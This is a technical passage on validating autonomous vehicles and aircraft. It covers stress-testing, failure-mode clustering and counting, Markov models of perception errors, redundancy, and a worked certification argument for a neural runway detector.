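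Both methods trained for 1,000 episodes, which Warner and colleagues leave out when they describe the methods as finding failures in just 300. The last row of the table, calculated from their run times, gives the training and evaluation time per collision found in evaluation. (Training also produced about 877 collisions with stress testing and 24 with diffusion sampling.) Tuning the stress-testing agent took another 4,500 episodes, 300 for each of 15 combinations of settings. Diffusion sampling may have done poorly because its training was short. Delecki and colleagues had used 100,000 simulations for the lander and the F-16.

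**Likelihood.** Warner and colleagues conclude that diffusion sampling finds more likely failures because their average log-probability is higher. These scores are hard to compare because each is a sum over time steps that ends at the collision, so longer episodes add more terms. For a car 50 metres ahead and 4 metres to the side, the noise model has standard deviations of 2 metres along the road and about 0.2 metres across it. Ordinary noise then adds about −2 per step, so an episode of 1,000 steps would score about −2,000 and one that ends in a collision after 500 steps about −1,000. The stress-testing agent's reward favours early collisions, so its lower average more plausibly comes from stranger noise, but the averages alone can't confirm this.

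The study also describes the diffusion failures as more diverse. But nine collisions are too few to measure diversity, and the team analysed only the stress-testing failures for common patterns. The earlier coverage test on the lander and the F-16 is better evidence of variety.

The team treats the noise model as an upper bound set by a safety specification, and did not measure the truck's sensors. They argue that a truck whose sensors meet the specification should be at least as safe as the simulated one. This argument covers the size of the errors but not how long they last. The score treats errors at different steps as independent, and the chance that 100 independent errors all point left is below $10^{-30}$. A badly aligned sensor could produce 100 leftward errors in a row, each well within the specification.

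The team classified four of the nine diffusion collisions as unavoidable, because avoiding them would have required braking harder than the truck's limit of 7 m/s². They classified the other five as planner failures. However, a planner that braked earlier might have prevented some of the four as well, because the required braking passed the limit only 0.23 seconds before impact on average. Ten other episodes were near misses, in which the time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds.

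### Principal components of the truck's failures

Warner and colleagues then looked for common patterns in 300 failures from the trained stress-testing agent. Each failure is a long list of position errors, with one pair for each time step. *Principal component analysis* finds the few patterns, called components, that account for most of the differences between such lists. For example, if every failure's error at one time step were double its error at the previous step, a single component would describe both errors.

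With one failure per row in a matrix $D$, after subtracting the average failure $\mu$, the analysis and its inverse are

$$D^*=D\,V_k,\qquad \hat D=D^*V_k^\top+\mu$$

The columns of $V_k$ are the first $k$ components. $D^*$ describes each failure with only $k$ numbers, and $\hat D$ turns those numbers back into noise that the simulator can replay. The team grouped the components with K-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of several cluster centres, and found three clusters. They converted these back into three noise patterns, which they call "eigenfailures". When they replayed the patterns in the same and similar scenarios, the truck crashed in every scenario tested. The trained agent also transferred to scenarios with the cut-in five metres closer or farther away, where all 100 episodes of each kind ended in a collision.

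The replays give engineers repeatable test cases, which are valuable because the practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) had no general solution for critical failures that they could not reproduce. However, the three clusters may not be three distinct failure modes. K-means returns as many clusters as the analyst requests, and an agent prone to mode collapse may have produced three versions of one failure. Every reconstructed pattern also includes the average $\mu$. If $\mu$ alone makes the truck crash, engineers can learn little from the replays about how the clusters differ.

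For errors along the road, the first three components explained only 40% of the variance, so the reconstructed patterns leave out most of the variation. Much of that variation may be random noise with no effect on the outcome, in which case leaving it out does not matter. Principal component analysis finds what varies most between failures, which can differ from what causes them. Warner and colleagues infer from the greater variation in errors along the road that these matter more than sideways errors. But they also report that a leftward error is necessary for a collision. A necessary cause would be present in every failure and so would vary little.

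The search method produced one feature of the patterns. Before the leftward error that caused the collision, the agent added a rightward error that was not needed to cause it. An engineer who mistook this rightward error for a property of the truck would look for a nonexistent fault.

### Grouping by rules and events

Engineers can also describe failures in words before grouping them. *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data* (2017) sorted 10,000 simulated ACAS X encounters, including 863 near mid-air collisions, with a tree of yes-or-no rules. A typical rule is "at some point, an advisory is active and the pilot is responding". The algorithm searches for short rules that separate near-collisions cleanly from safe encounters. The tree was limited to four levels, so it could produce at most 16 groups. It produced all 16, six of which were made up of near-collisions.

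One group contained just two encounters, in which one aircraft accelerated sharply towards the other about five seconds before the near collision. No reasonable collision avoidance system could have prevented these near collisions, so designers can set them aside.

Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, remove such cases before grouping. They tested two driving controllers in a simple highway simulator and counted a collision only if the other car had left a safe gap when it began its manoeuvre. With both cars at 25 m/s, their formula gives

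$$25\times0.2+5=10\text{ metres}$$

where 0.2 seconds is the assumed reaction time and 5 metres the minimum gap. At that speed, a car covers 10 metres in 0.4 seconds, so some of the remaining "valid" failures still involve very aggressive driving by the other car.

They then wrote each failure as a sequence of events, such as "cuts in, brakes, brakes, collision". The distance between two failures is the number of events one must insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other. An algorithm linked each failure to its nearest neighbours and looked for tightly connected groups. This grouped about 200 failures per controller into about 12 modes.

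The count of 12 groups depends partly on human judgement, since Humeniuk and colleagues tuned the grouping to match about 100 scenarios that people had sorted into seven groups. It also depends on the search, because their full method found up to 70% more groups than the alternatives. Engineers can test a group more practically by making one repair and replaying the stored failures to see whether it fixes them all.

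### Has the search found every mode?

Ecologists face a similar question when they estimate how many species a survey missed. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied their methods to software testing. The Good–Turing rule, introduced earlier for unlisted conditions, estimates the chance that the next failure belongs to a new mode. A second formula, Chao1, estimates the total number of modes:

$$\hat S=S+\frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

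Here $S$ is the number of modes seen in $n$ failures, $f_1$ the number seen exactly once and $f_2$ the number seen exactly twice. Suppose an engineer sorts nine collisions into four modes with five, two, one and one members. The chance that the next collision belongs to a new mode is about 2/9, or 22%, and the estimated total is 5.8 modes.

Such estimates can be quite inaccurate. In one of Böhme's tests, a program had shown 4,944 distinct behaviours after 12 hours, and the formula gave an estimated total of about 6,370. After a week, the program had shown 5,392, and the estimate had fallen to 5,408.

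The number of failures sets a firmer limit on which modes the engineer can find, by the same arithmetic as the failure-free test. If a mode accounts for 28% of failures, there is a 5% chance that none of nine collisions comes from it. If it accounts for 1%, the engineer needs 299 failures to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%.

Seeing every failure mode at least once takes more failures than seeing one particular mode. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) treats a similar question about traffic scenarios as the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to collect every type of coupon. With 12 equally common failure modes, 63 failures give a 95% chance of having seen them all. If engineers split the same failures into 24 equally common modes, they need 145.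 Roßberg and colleagues also add an imaginary unseen category with a chosen frequency, so their data can be complete only for categories at least that common.

All these calculations assume that the failures are independent draws in their true proportions, which stress testing badly violates. If each of the truck's three clusters has many members, the Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next failure is a new kind is zero, but this applies only to failures found by the same stress-testing agent. Böhme likewise warns that such claims cover only the inputs the search can generate. A search can also miss a mode, just as an importance sampling proposal can miss a failure region. Measuring coverage, as Delecki and colleagues did, requires a large set of true failures from plain simulation, which produced none for the truck in 2,000 runs.

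Agreement between searches with different biases is better evidence. If stress testing, diffusion sampling and a large plain sample all find the same failure modes, a common mode is less likely to be missing. Rare modes can still be missing, and there may be many of them. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if hazards have a long tail of rare triggers, finding enough of them may cost more than any developer can afford. The practitioners in *In the Driver's Seat* knew of no established method for deciding when their scenarios were sufficient.

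No finite search can therefore show that a list of failure modes is complete, but engineers can bound the probability of the missing modes. If a system's failure probability is 0.001 and unseen modes account for 22% of failures, their combined probability is 0.00022. Plain simulation can provide a bound without any list of modes. The truck's 2,000 collision-free runs put the combined probability of all its failure modes, known and unknown, below 0.15% for that one scenario and noise model.

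## From component errors to system failures over time

Engineers can test a perception component, such as a camera and the neural network that interprets its images, far more often than they can test a whole vehicle. To use those tests in a safety argument, they have to convert errors per image into accidents per hour. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) found in *The missing link* that an earlier safety case template lacked this step. The template's sample claims were that a car crashes at most 89 times per million miles and that a detector identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images containing them, with no argument connecting the two.

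### Why an error rate per image is not an accident rate

Suppose two cameras each miss a stopped car in 10% of images. The first misses a random tenth of the images of every car, while the second misses every image of one car in ten and no images of the others. Software that remembers recent detections can fill the first camera's gaps, but a vehicle that relies on the second camera will drive into one stopped car in ten.

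Most driving software has such a memory. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a tracker that loses a stopped car only after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses then lead to a crash. The number of consecutive errors can therefore matter more than the total. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle and found that the share of simulations without a collision rose with the detection rate up to about 75%, then levelled off. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps between detections were short.

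Errors also occur together because they share causes. *PEM* (2023), a study of how to model perception errors, lists as causes the object's position, size and material, and whether something blocks the view. For example, a parked lorry can hide several pedestrians at once and keep them hidden for seconds.

Most errors do no harm. Failing to detect an oncoming car matters if the vehicle is about to turn left across its path, but not if the car is far away. Salay and colleagues therefore define a *hazardous misperception pattern* as a driving situation in which a wrong manoeuvre causes a crash, together with the sequences of errors that would cause that manoeuvre. Engineers then estimate how often the situation arises and how often one of those error sequences occurs in it.

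### A small example with persistent errors

A *Markov chain* is a model with a list of states and, for each state, the probabilities of moving to every other state in the next time step. Those probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the system got there.

Simplify the tracker so that three misses in a row make the vehicle unsafe. The states are then "detected", "one miss", "two misses" and "unsafe", and the chain never leaves "unsafe". With independent errors, the chance of a miss is 0.1 in every image. With persistent errors, suppose it is 0.02 after a detection and 0.82 after a miss. The long-run share of misses $m$ satisfies

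$$m=0.82\,m+0.02\,(1-m)$$

which gives $m=0.1$, so the two versions have the same error rate per image. The table starts both with a 10% chance of a miss and follows them for five images.

| Image | Detected | One miss | Two misses | Unsafe | Unsafe with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 0.018 | 0.082 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.900 | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.067 | 0.0010 |
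| 4 | 0.888 | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.079 | 0.0019 |
| 5 | 0.876 | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.091 | 0.0028 |

Each entry comes from the row above. For example, 0.067 is the 0.082 chance of having missed twice multiplied by the 0.82 chance of missing again. After five images, the vehicle has a 9.1% chance of being unsafe if errors persist and a 0.28% chance if they are independent.

The gap widens for longer runs of misses. Suppose a crash takes 14 consecutive misses, as with the real tracker, and an approach has 14 images. The probability of a crash is $0.1^{14}$, or one in 100 trillion, if errors are independent, and $0.1\times0.82^{13}$, or about one in 130, if they persist. Testers who shuffle their images can measure the 10% miss rate but not the 82% chance that a miss follows a miss, which requires video with the images in order.

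### From an error table to a model of the whole system

A perception component's error table, or *confusion matrix*, shows what share of the images of each true situation received each label. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, showed how to turn it into a Markov chain. For each state of the vehicle, they work out which action the controller would take in response to each label. The probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is then the total share of the labels that lead there:

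$$P(s,s')=\sum_{y\,:\,s\to s'}C(y\mid\text{true situation})$$

In their example, a car must stop beside a pedestrian on the pavement. The classifier labels the pedestrian correctly in 10 of 15 images, as some other object in 2 and as empty space in 3. The car starts so fast that it has to slow down at each of the next ten steps to stop in time. The labels "pedestrian" and "object" both make it slow down, but at the last step only "pedestrian" makes it stop. The probability of stopping correctly is therefore

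$$\left(\tfrac{12}{15}\right)^9\times\tfrac{10}{15}\approx0.0895$$

With a classifier that is right two thirds of the time, the car stops correctly 9% of the time. Badithela and colleagues print this probability as 0.895, with the decimal point misplaced.

This calculation assumes that the classifier's errors are independent from one step to the next, although it classifies the same pedestrian each time. If the first label persisted, the car would stop correctly in 67% of cases. Persistence therefore makes a system safer if a single error is enough to cause failure, and more dangerous if it can tolerate isolated errors.

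Engineers usually leave the arithmetic to a *probabilistic model checker*, a program such as PRISM or Storm. They supply the chain and a safety rule written in formal logic, such as "the car never passes a pedestrian without stopping". If $h(s)$ is the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state from $s$, the program sets $h$ to 1 for unsafe states, to 0 for states that can never lead to one, and solves

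$$h(s)=\sum_{s'}P(s,s')\,h(s')$$

for the rest. With a time limit of $H$ steps, it applies the transition probabilities $H$ times, as in the table above. The calculation has no sampling error, so a probability of $10^{-14}$ needs no more runs than one of 0.1. It is only as accurate as the transition probabilities, however.

Engineers can also use the same model to work out how well the component must perform. Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, recommend leaving uncertain probabilities as symbols early in a design. Their example is a delivery drone that must land wherever it loses its radio connection, which happens more often in a city than in a suburb. If the probabilities are left as symbols, engineers can solve for the values at which the drone becomes too likely to land on a ground robot.

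### Splitting a task into scenarios

An error table that mixes good and bad conditions produces a misleading Markov chain. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) used a single table from 11,108 images to analyse TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that helps an aircraft follow a taxiway's centreline. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) split the images by lighting. TaxiNet estimated the aircraft's heading correctly in 91% of bright images and 54% of dark ones.

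TaxiNet also made different kinds of error in bright and dark images. When the aircraft was 1.6 to 4.8 metres to one side of the centreline but pointing roughly straight ahead, TaxiNet was right in at most 85% of bright images and 11% of dark ones. In the dark, it usually estimated that the aircraft was on the centreline but pointing to one side, so the controller would correct the aircraft's heading instead of its position.

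Watson and colleagues divide a journey into *scenarios*, each with one environmental condition and a fixed number of time steps. They analyse it as follows:

1. **Build a chain for each condition.** Turn the condition's error table into transition probabilities, using known models of the controller and the vehicle's motion.
2. **Summarise each scenario.** For every starting state, compute the probability of failure, collected in a vector $b$, and the probability of ending in each safe state, collected in a matrix $A$.
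3. **Join the summaries.** If scenario 1 comes before scenario 2, the failure probabilities for the whole journey are

$$b_1+A_1b_2$$

In a small example from the paper, a system that starts a scenario in state 1 has a 0.2 probability of failing during it, a 0.6 probability of ending in state 1 and a 0.2 probability of ending in state 2. From state 2, the probability of failure is 0.1. The probability of failing within two such scenarios is therefore 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34. Compounding the 0.2 over both scenarios would give 0.36, because it ignores the chance that the system has moved to the safer state 2.

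For TaxiNet, failure meant straying more than 8 metres from the centreline or turning more than 35 degrees away from it. Each scenario lasted 20 steps. The table gives the highest failure probability if the aircraft starts in the stated position at least 90% of the time.

| Lighting | Starts on the centreline, pointing straight | Starts on the far right |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% | 21.5% |
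| Bright, then dark | 32.3% | 45.2% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% | 45.5% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% | 61.3% |
| One pooled table | 30.7% | 39.9% |

From a good start, the pooled estimate is ten times too high for a bright journey and just over half the true value for a dark one. It assumes that lighting is drawn independently at every step, although conditions don't switch between day and night from one image to the next.

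The second case study was a simulated model race car that uses lidar. From a good start, it failed on at most 6.9% of tracks with four right turns but 33.8% of those with four left turns. The failure rate was 51.4% on tracks with a right turn, two straights and a single left turn. The car also did badly on left turns when it started on the right side of the track, so the earlier segments may have put it on that side before the left turn. An average failure rate per turn would not capture such an effect.

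If nobody knows the order of the conditions in advance, Watson and colleagues look for a limit on the starting position that still holds after every scenario. If each scenario then fails with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$, a journey of $k$ scenarios fails with a probability of at most

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$$

For TaxiNet in bright light, $\varepsilon$ can be 0.01, so the probability of at least one failure in five scenarios is at most 4.9%. For any mixture of bright and dark conditions, $\varepsilon$ is 0.306, and the bound rises to 84%.

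Watson and colleagues warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because their models are coarse. The TaxiNet model divides the taxiway into strips about 3 metres wide and assumes that perception errors depend only on the strip, the heading and the lighting. Given those conditions, it treats the error on each image as independent, although consecutive images of the same taxiway look nearly identical. Including lighting accounts for errors that persist because it is dark, but not for errors that persist because a confusing mark on the ground stays in view.

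### Intervals instead of single probabilities

A small error in a transition probability can grow over many steps. Suppose the 82% chance that a miss follows a miss came from 100 observations. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 73% to 89%, so the probability of 14 consecutive misses ranges from 0.17% to 2.2%, a thirteenfold difference.

An *interval Markov model* keeps the whole range of probabilities for each transition, and the model checker searches for the combination of values that makes failure most likely. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) widen the intervals to cover the error from grouping different conditions into one state. For example, a model may treat every distance from 40 to 50 metres as one state, though a detector usually does worse at 50. They estimate how performance varies within a state using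 logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. In simulated emergency braking with the object detector YOLO11, their models did not overstate safety, whereas simpler ones did.

Such a guarantee holds only where the error table still applies. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) check this with new data before the system moves to a new environment. For each state, they compute the Bayesian probability that the new error rates lie within the old intervals. Wider intervals make a match more likely but weaken the safety claim.

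States with little new data can have a very low probability of a match, so Peper and colleagues summarise the whole system by the median across states. The median separated familiar from changed environments well in their tests. But it can be high even when almost half of the states fit badly, and those may be the states where failures happen. Their formal guarantee covers only the most conservative version of the check.

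### Overlapping hazards and failures

The chains so far begin with the danger already present. Over a year of driving, danger comes and goes, and a perception failure usually matters only if it overlaps with a hazard. The accident rate from overlooked hazards is

$$\text{hazards per hour}\times P(\text{overlooked}\mid\text{hazard})\times P(\text{accident}\mid\text{overlooked hazard})$$

If a vehicle meets ten hazards an hour, overlooks one in 10,000 of them, and has an accident in one in 100 of the cases it overlooks, its accident rate is $10^{-5}$ per hour. The one in 10,000 is the probability of an error given that a hazard is present, and an error rate averaged over all driving can greatly underestimate it. If heavy rain makes other drivers brake suddenly and also blinds the camera, hazards and errors will coincide more often than they would by chance.

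*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) presents such a model with eight states, defined by whether the car is at an intersection, whether it is travelling faster than 15 m/s, and whether it faces a hazard that requires braking. Accidents can start only in the four states with such a hazard. In each of these, the perception system may briefly miss the hazard, and the driving policy (the software that chooses manoeuvres) may respond wrongly even when the perception system has detected the hazard.

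They took the transition rates between the eight states from recordings of human drivers on multi-lane roads, and the duration of perception failures from their own earlier work. In fast driving between intersections, a failure to notice a hazard lasts 0.8 seconds on average. They had no data on how often hazards turn into accidents, so they tried a range of values in five studies. The table gives results after 9,100 hours, a little over a year of non-stop driving.

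| Failures allowed in all braking states | Serious accident | Minor accident |
|---|---|---|
| Perception overlooks 1 hazard in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.12% |
| Perception overlooks 1 hazard in 10,000 | about 0.01% | about 0.012% |
| Policy fails at a rate of $10^{-5}$ on detected hazards | 1.2% | just over 2% |
| Policy fails at that rate, and overlooked hazards can also cause accidents | 1.8% | 3% |

Popov and colleagues conclude that the system's overall failure rate depends mostly on how often the policy fails on correctly detected hazards. In their last study, the results fell into two groups according to that rate. The experiments alone can't prove this, because perception errors were also more common in the worse group, but the arithmetic supports it. If perception overlooks one hazard in 10,000 and the policy then fails at a rate of $10^{-3}$, missed hazards contribute $10^{-7}$ to the overall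 failure rate, compared with $10^{-5}$ from hazards that perception detected on time.

The absolute figures are doubtful because of how the team estimated the transition rates. A rate should be the number of transitions divided by the total time spent in the starting state. The published rates appear to be based on the average wait before each kind of transition, and the team acknowledges in the appendix that it ignored how often each occurred. Cars driving fast through an intersection without braking left that state 3,111 times. They left it by starting to brake hard, while still fast and in the intersection, only twice, yet this transition has a rate of 1,800 per hour, the highest of the seven out of that state. If the model treats the published rates as competing, its car makes this transition on 25% of exits from the state instead of 0.06%.

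The results also suggest that the model overestimates how much time the car spends braking. If the policy's failure rate is per hour like the others, a 3% chance of an accident in 9,100 hours means that the car brakes about a third of the time. Correcting the rates may therefore change the advice to first improve perception during fast driving between intersections, since that advice depends on how much time the car spends in each state.

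### Updating the model during a mission

A robot can also update its own Markov model while it works. In *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023) simulated an underwater robot that inspects and cleans the mooring chains of floating wind turbines. Before each cleaning attempt, the robot's software updates an interval Markov model and runs a model checker on every plan for the remaining chains. It keeps the plans that have at most a 5% probability of catastrophic damage and for which the robot has enough battery power, then picks one that cleans the most chains.

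Failed cleaning attempts are common enough to count. If experts expect a rate of $\lambda_0$ and trust that figure as much as $t_0$ hours of observation, then after $n$ failures in $t$ hours the estimate is

$$\lambda=\frac{t_0\lambda_0+n}{t_0+t}$$

Experts may disagree, so the method accepts a range for both the expected failure rate and the weight given to it. Suppose they expect between 0.016 and 0.018 failures per hour and give that belief a weight of 10 to 20 hours. After one failure in 20 hours, the estimate is between 0.033 and 0.039 failures per hour.

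Catastrophic damage has never happened, so the data contain only hours without it, and the prior matters much more. As in conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs, and the method finds the lowest and highest average damage rates that any prior consistent with those beliefs could give. In the simulation, the assessor assigned roughly an 88% chance to a damage rate below $10^{-8}$, a 10% chance to a rate between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$, and a 2% chance to a higher rate.

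The last 2% of prior probability controls the upper limit. If the experts' beliefs set no maximum rate, the worst prior places that 2% near $1/t$, a rate just low enough that damage could plausibly not have occurred yet. The highest average rate is then about $0.0075/t$. After 100 hours without damage, that is $7.5\times10^{-5}$ per hour, hundreds of times the rate that the experts are almost certain is not exceeded. When $t$ is near zero, there is no useful limit, so the robot needs damage-free hours from earlier missions. The interval bounds only the average rate under these beliefs, so the true rate can lie outside it.

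In one simulated mission with six chains, the robot failed twice to clean the third chain before succeeding on the third attempt. Of the eight plans that included cleaning it, all were acceptable before the first attempt, seven before the second and five before the third. Each failure had used energy and made further failures look more likely.

### Redundant channels

Engineers often add a second channel, such as a radar beside a camera, to detect what the first one misses. If either channel can trigger braking, the vehicle misses an obstacle only when both channels do. False alarms roughly add up, since either channel can cause one. Multiplying the two channels' probabilities of missing an obstacle gives the probability that both miss it only if their failures are independent.

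Let $f_1(x)$ and $f_2(x)$ be the channels' failure probabilities under condition $x$, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ their averages over the operational model. If the channels fail independently once $x$ is fixed, then

$$P(\text{both fail})=\mathbb{E}[f_1(x)f_2(x)]=p_1p_2+\mathrm{Cov}\big(f_1(x),f_2(x)\big)$$

The covariance is positive if both channels tend to fail under the same conditions. Multiplying their failure probabilities gives the correct probability of joint failure only if the covariance is zero, for example because one channel works equally well in all conditions.

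The original runway camera failed on 1% of approaches, so multiplying gives 0.0001 for two of them. But each fails on 8% of foggy approaches and 0.22% of clear ones. Treating them as independent within each kind of weather gives

$$0.1\times0.08^2+0.9\times0.0022^2\approx0.00064$$

This figure is still far too low. Both cameras fail whenever the runway lights are off in fog or a low sun is straight ahead, so they always fail together. The true joint failure probability is therefore 0.01, and the second camera does not reduce it. Adding a radar that failed on 1% of approaches regardless of light or weather would reduce it to 0.0001.

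Shared causes matter more as the channels become more reliable. In the earlier calculation, each channel failed in one hour out of 31,600, and 1% of its failures also disabled the other channel. This gave about 300 times as many joint failures as multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities would. If each channel instead fails in one hour out of 1,000, the factor is only 11.

Engineers can measure some of the dependence between two channels' errors by running both channels on the same recordings. If each channel misses 1% of a million obstacles and their errors are independent, both should miss the same obstacle about 100 times, so 2,000 joint misses would indicate a strong shared cause. This method works only if joint failures are frequent enough to count. At the failure rates required for aircraft they are too rare, so engineers have to use the system's design to justify multiplying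 the two channels' failure probabilities.

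## How aviation certification uses failure probabilities

Aviation authorities limit how often each function of an aircraft may fail, with lower limits for failures that have worse consequences. Engineers can check hardware against these limits by testing parts and combining the results. For software, they follow a prescribed development process instead, because nobody can measure such low failure rates in a program. Neural networks don't fit that process well, so some makers now propose to measure the network's failure probability, which is realistic only where the limit is fairly high.

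### From hazards to numbers

A certification project starts with a functional hazard analysis. Engineers divide the aircraft into systems and subsystems, list what each one does, and ask what would happen if it stopped working or gave a wrong result. The severity of the outcome determines the highest acceptable failure probability. It also determines the *development assurance level*, which sets how rigorously the makers must develop and check the function. Durand and colleagues reproduce the scale from the industry's guidelines and give examples for a notional autonomous aircraft:

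| Severity | Limit per flight hour | Assurance level | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | $10^{-9}$ | A | Wrong pitch angle |
| Hazardous | $10^{-7}$ | B | Wrong latitude |
| Major | $10^{-5}$ | C | Runway not detected |
| Minor | May exceed $10^{-5}$ | D | – |

Engineers then use a *fault tree* to work out how much each component may contribute. The tree starts with the hazard and traces back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose, for example, that wrong guidance close to the ground is hazardous, and that it happens only if the runway detector reports a wrong position and a separate monitor fails to notice. If the monitor misses one such error in 1,000, the detector may make one on up to 1 approach in 10,000:

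$$10^{-4}\times10^{-3}=10^{-7}$$

If the monitor misses one error in 100, the detector's limit falls to $10^{-5}$. As with redundant channels, the detector's errors and the monitor's errors may share a cause, so the 1 in 1,000 must be the monitor's miss rate on the errors the detector actually makes.

### Why software has a level instead of a failure rate

Engineers can measure how often hardware parts wear out and break by running many copies. Software fails because of design mistakes rather than wear, and these mistakes are present from the start but cause failures only on certain inputs. Testing a program directly against the catastrophic limit would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, as calculated earlier. Authorities therefore ask for evidence of how the developers worked, and the assurance level sets how much. If the developers have done everything that level A prescribes, the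 authority accepts the program for a catastrophic function, although this doesn't demonstrate a failure rate of $10^{-9}$.

Learned components weaken the evidence that this process produces. Engineers can't trace a network's parameters to requirements, and a standard check on testing also stops working. In conventional software, testers measure *structural coverage*, the share of the code that their tests have run. If a program does something different below 200 feet, a test suite that never goes below 200 feet leaves that code unused, and the gap shows. In a neural network, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. A single test case can therefore reach 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out. (The three work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace.)

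They also describe how developers train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a much smaller one in the aircraft. The conversion can change the network's answers slightly, so tests of the original network don't fully apply to the version in the aircraft.

### The runway detector argument

Durand and Dubois worked for the aircraft developer Xwing and wrote their study with Moss, who led the work on mapping failure regions. They keep the hazard analysis and the assurance level but add a measured failure probability for the network. Their argument for the runway detector goes as follows:

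1. **Set the requirement.** The hazard analysis classes a missed runway as major. The detector gets level C and a limit of $10^{-4}$ per approach.
2. **Describe the conditions.** The full list includes location, roll angle and time of day. The worked example uses only the descent angle, centred on 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the distance to the runway, up to 4 nautical miles.
3. **Hold back test data.** Developers train on 23,442 real images from 45 flights and 5,000 synthetic ones. A separate team keeps 3,488 real images from nine other flights, and no landing contributes images to both sets.
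4. **Convert the network** for the aircraft's computer, and run all final tests on the converted version.
5. **Estimate the failure probability** with Bayesian safety validation, the surrogate method described earlier, and compare it with the requirement.

The estimate was $5.8\times10^{-3}$, or 58 times the limit. Durand and colleagues had stopped the algorithm early, after 33 iterations, to show what an applicant could do after missing a target. The developers could improve the network, provided that the certification team described the failures only in general terms and kept the failing images secret. They could check the simulator by repeating some of the test conditions in real flights. Or they could switch the detector on only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, which Durand and colleagues say would meet the limit.

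### What the evidence supports

Each iteration tests three conditions, so the estimate comes from about 99 simulated images. Even 99 random draws without a failure would support only a claim that the failure probability is below 3%, with 95% confidence. A claim of $10^{-4}$ is 300 times stronger, and the difference comes entirely from the surrogate's assumption that similar conditions give similar results. The larger mapping study also gave 0.0058, but it used about 400 tests and a wider spread of descent angles, so the agreement may be partly luck.

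The 2-mile restriction depends on the surrogate's map being very accurate. Under the stated distribution of distances, about 82% of images come from within 2 miles. For the failure probability there to be $10^{-4}$, no more than 1.4% of the estimated failure probability can lie inside the boundary. That is possible, because a distant runway is small in the image and harder to find. But at the most common angle and close to the runway, a failing patch about 0.011 degrees wide and 20 metres long would be enough to reach that limit, and 99 tests could easily miss it. Durand and colleagues publish no new estimate for the restricted domain.

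The units don't match either, because the requirement is per approach and the estimate is per image. Converting between them depends on how long errors persist, as with the missed cars in the previous section. The landing system includes a tracker that follows the runway from image to image, so isolated misses would mostly be harmless. But the estimate covers only the network and gives no information about consecutive misses.

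There are too few real test images to show that the network meets the limit. Even if all 3,488 were independent and the network had found every runway, the 95% upper bound on its failure probability would be 0.00086, almost nine times the limit. But the images average about 390 per flight, and successive images from one landing look much alike. If the network succeeded or failed on all the images from a flight together, there would be only nine independent trials and the bound would be 28%. Durand and colleagues report average precision scores of 0.89 for the runway's outline and 0.99 for its corners, but these scores come from the validation set, which developers used to choose the network. An average precision score also doesn't convert into a failure probability.

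This restriction could mislead because the makers would choose its boundary after seeing the results. Suppose a detector fails on a random 1% of images at every distance. In 99 tests it will probably fail once or twice, and if those failures happen to lie beyond 2 miles, a 2-mile boundary will exclude them without making the detector any safer. The makers therefore need to set the boundary first and then choose new tests inside it. They must also redo the hazard analysis, since other equipment has to guide the aircraft until the detector comes on, which at 90 knots is 80 seconds before touchdown.

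Improving the network creates a similar problem, because an unacceptable network gets another chance to pass each time the certification team tests a new version on the same images. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one of 20 passed would be 64%. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, permits testing several models on one test set but warns that doing so carelessly invalidates the performance guarantee.

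A direct test is more practical here than for most aircraft functions. By the failure-free formula, showing a limit of $10^{-4}$ with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 approaches without a miss. Xwing's own cargo airline was making more than 400 flights a week with human pilots. With the camera and a frozen version of the network running on every flight, it could have collected that many in about 75 weeks. The real figure would be higher, since the same aircraft land at the same airports in the same weather, and the results would cover only those airports. (Durand and colleagues deliberately trained the network on all 65 airports the airline served, so its performance elsewhere could be worse.)

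The limit of $10^{-4}$ per approach may be too loose. On the general scale, the limit for a major failure is $10^{-5}$ per flight hour, which is ten times stricter if a cargo flight lasts about an hour. Showing that the system meets the stricter limit would take 300,000 approaches without a failure, or 14 years at the airline's pace.

### What became of the aircraft

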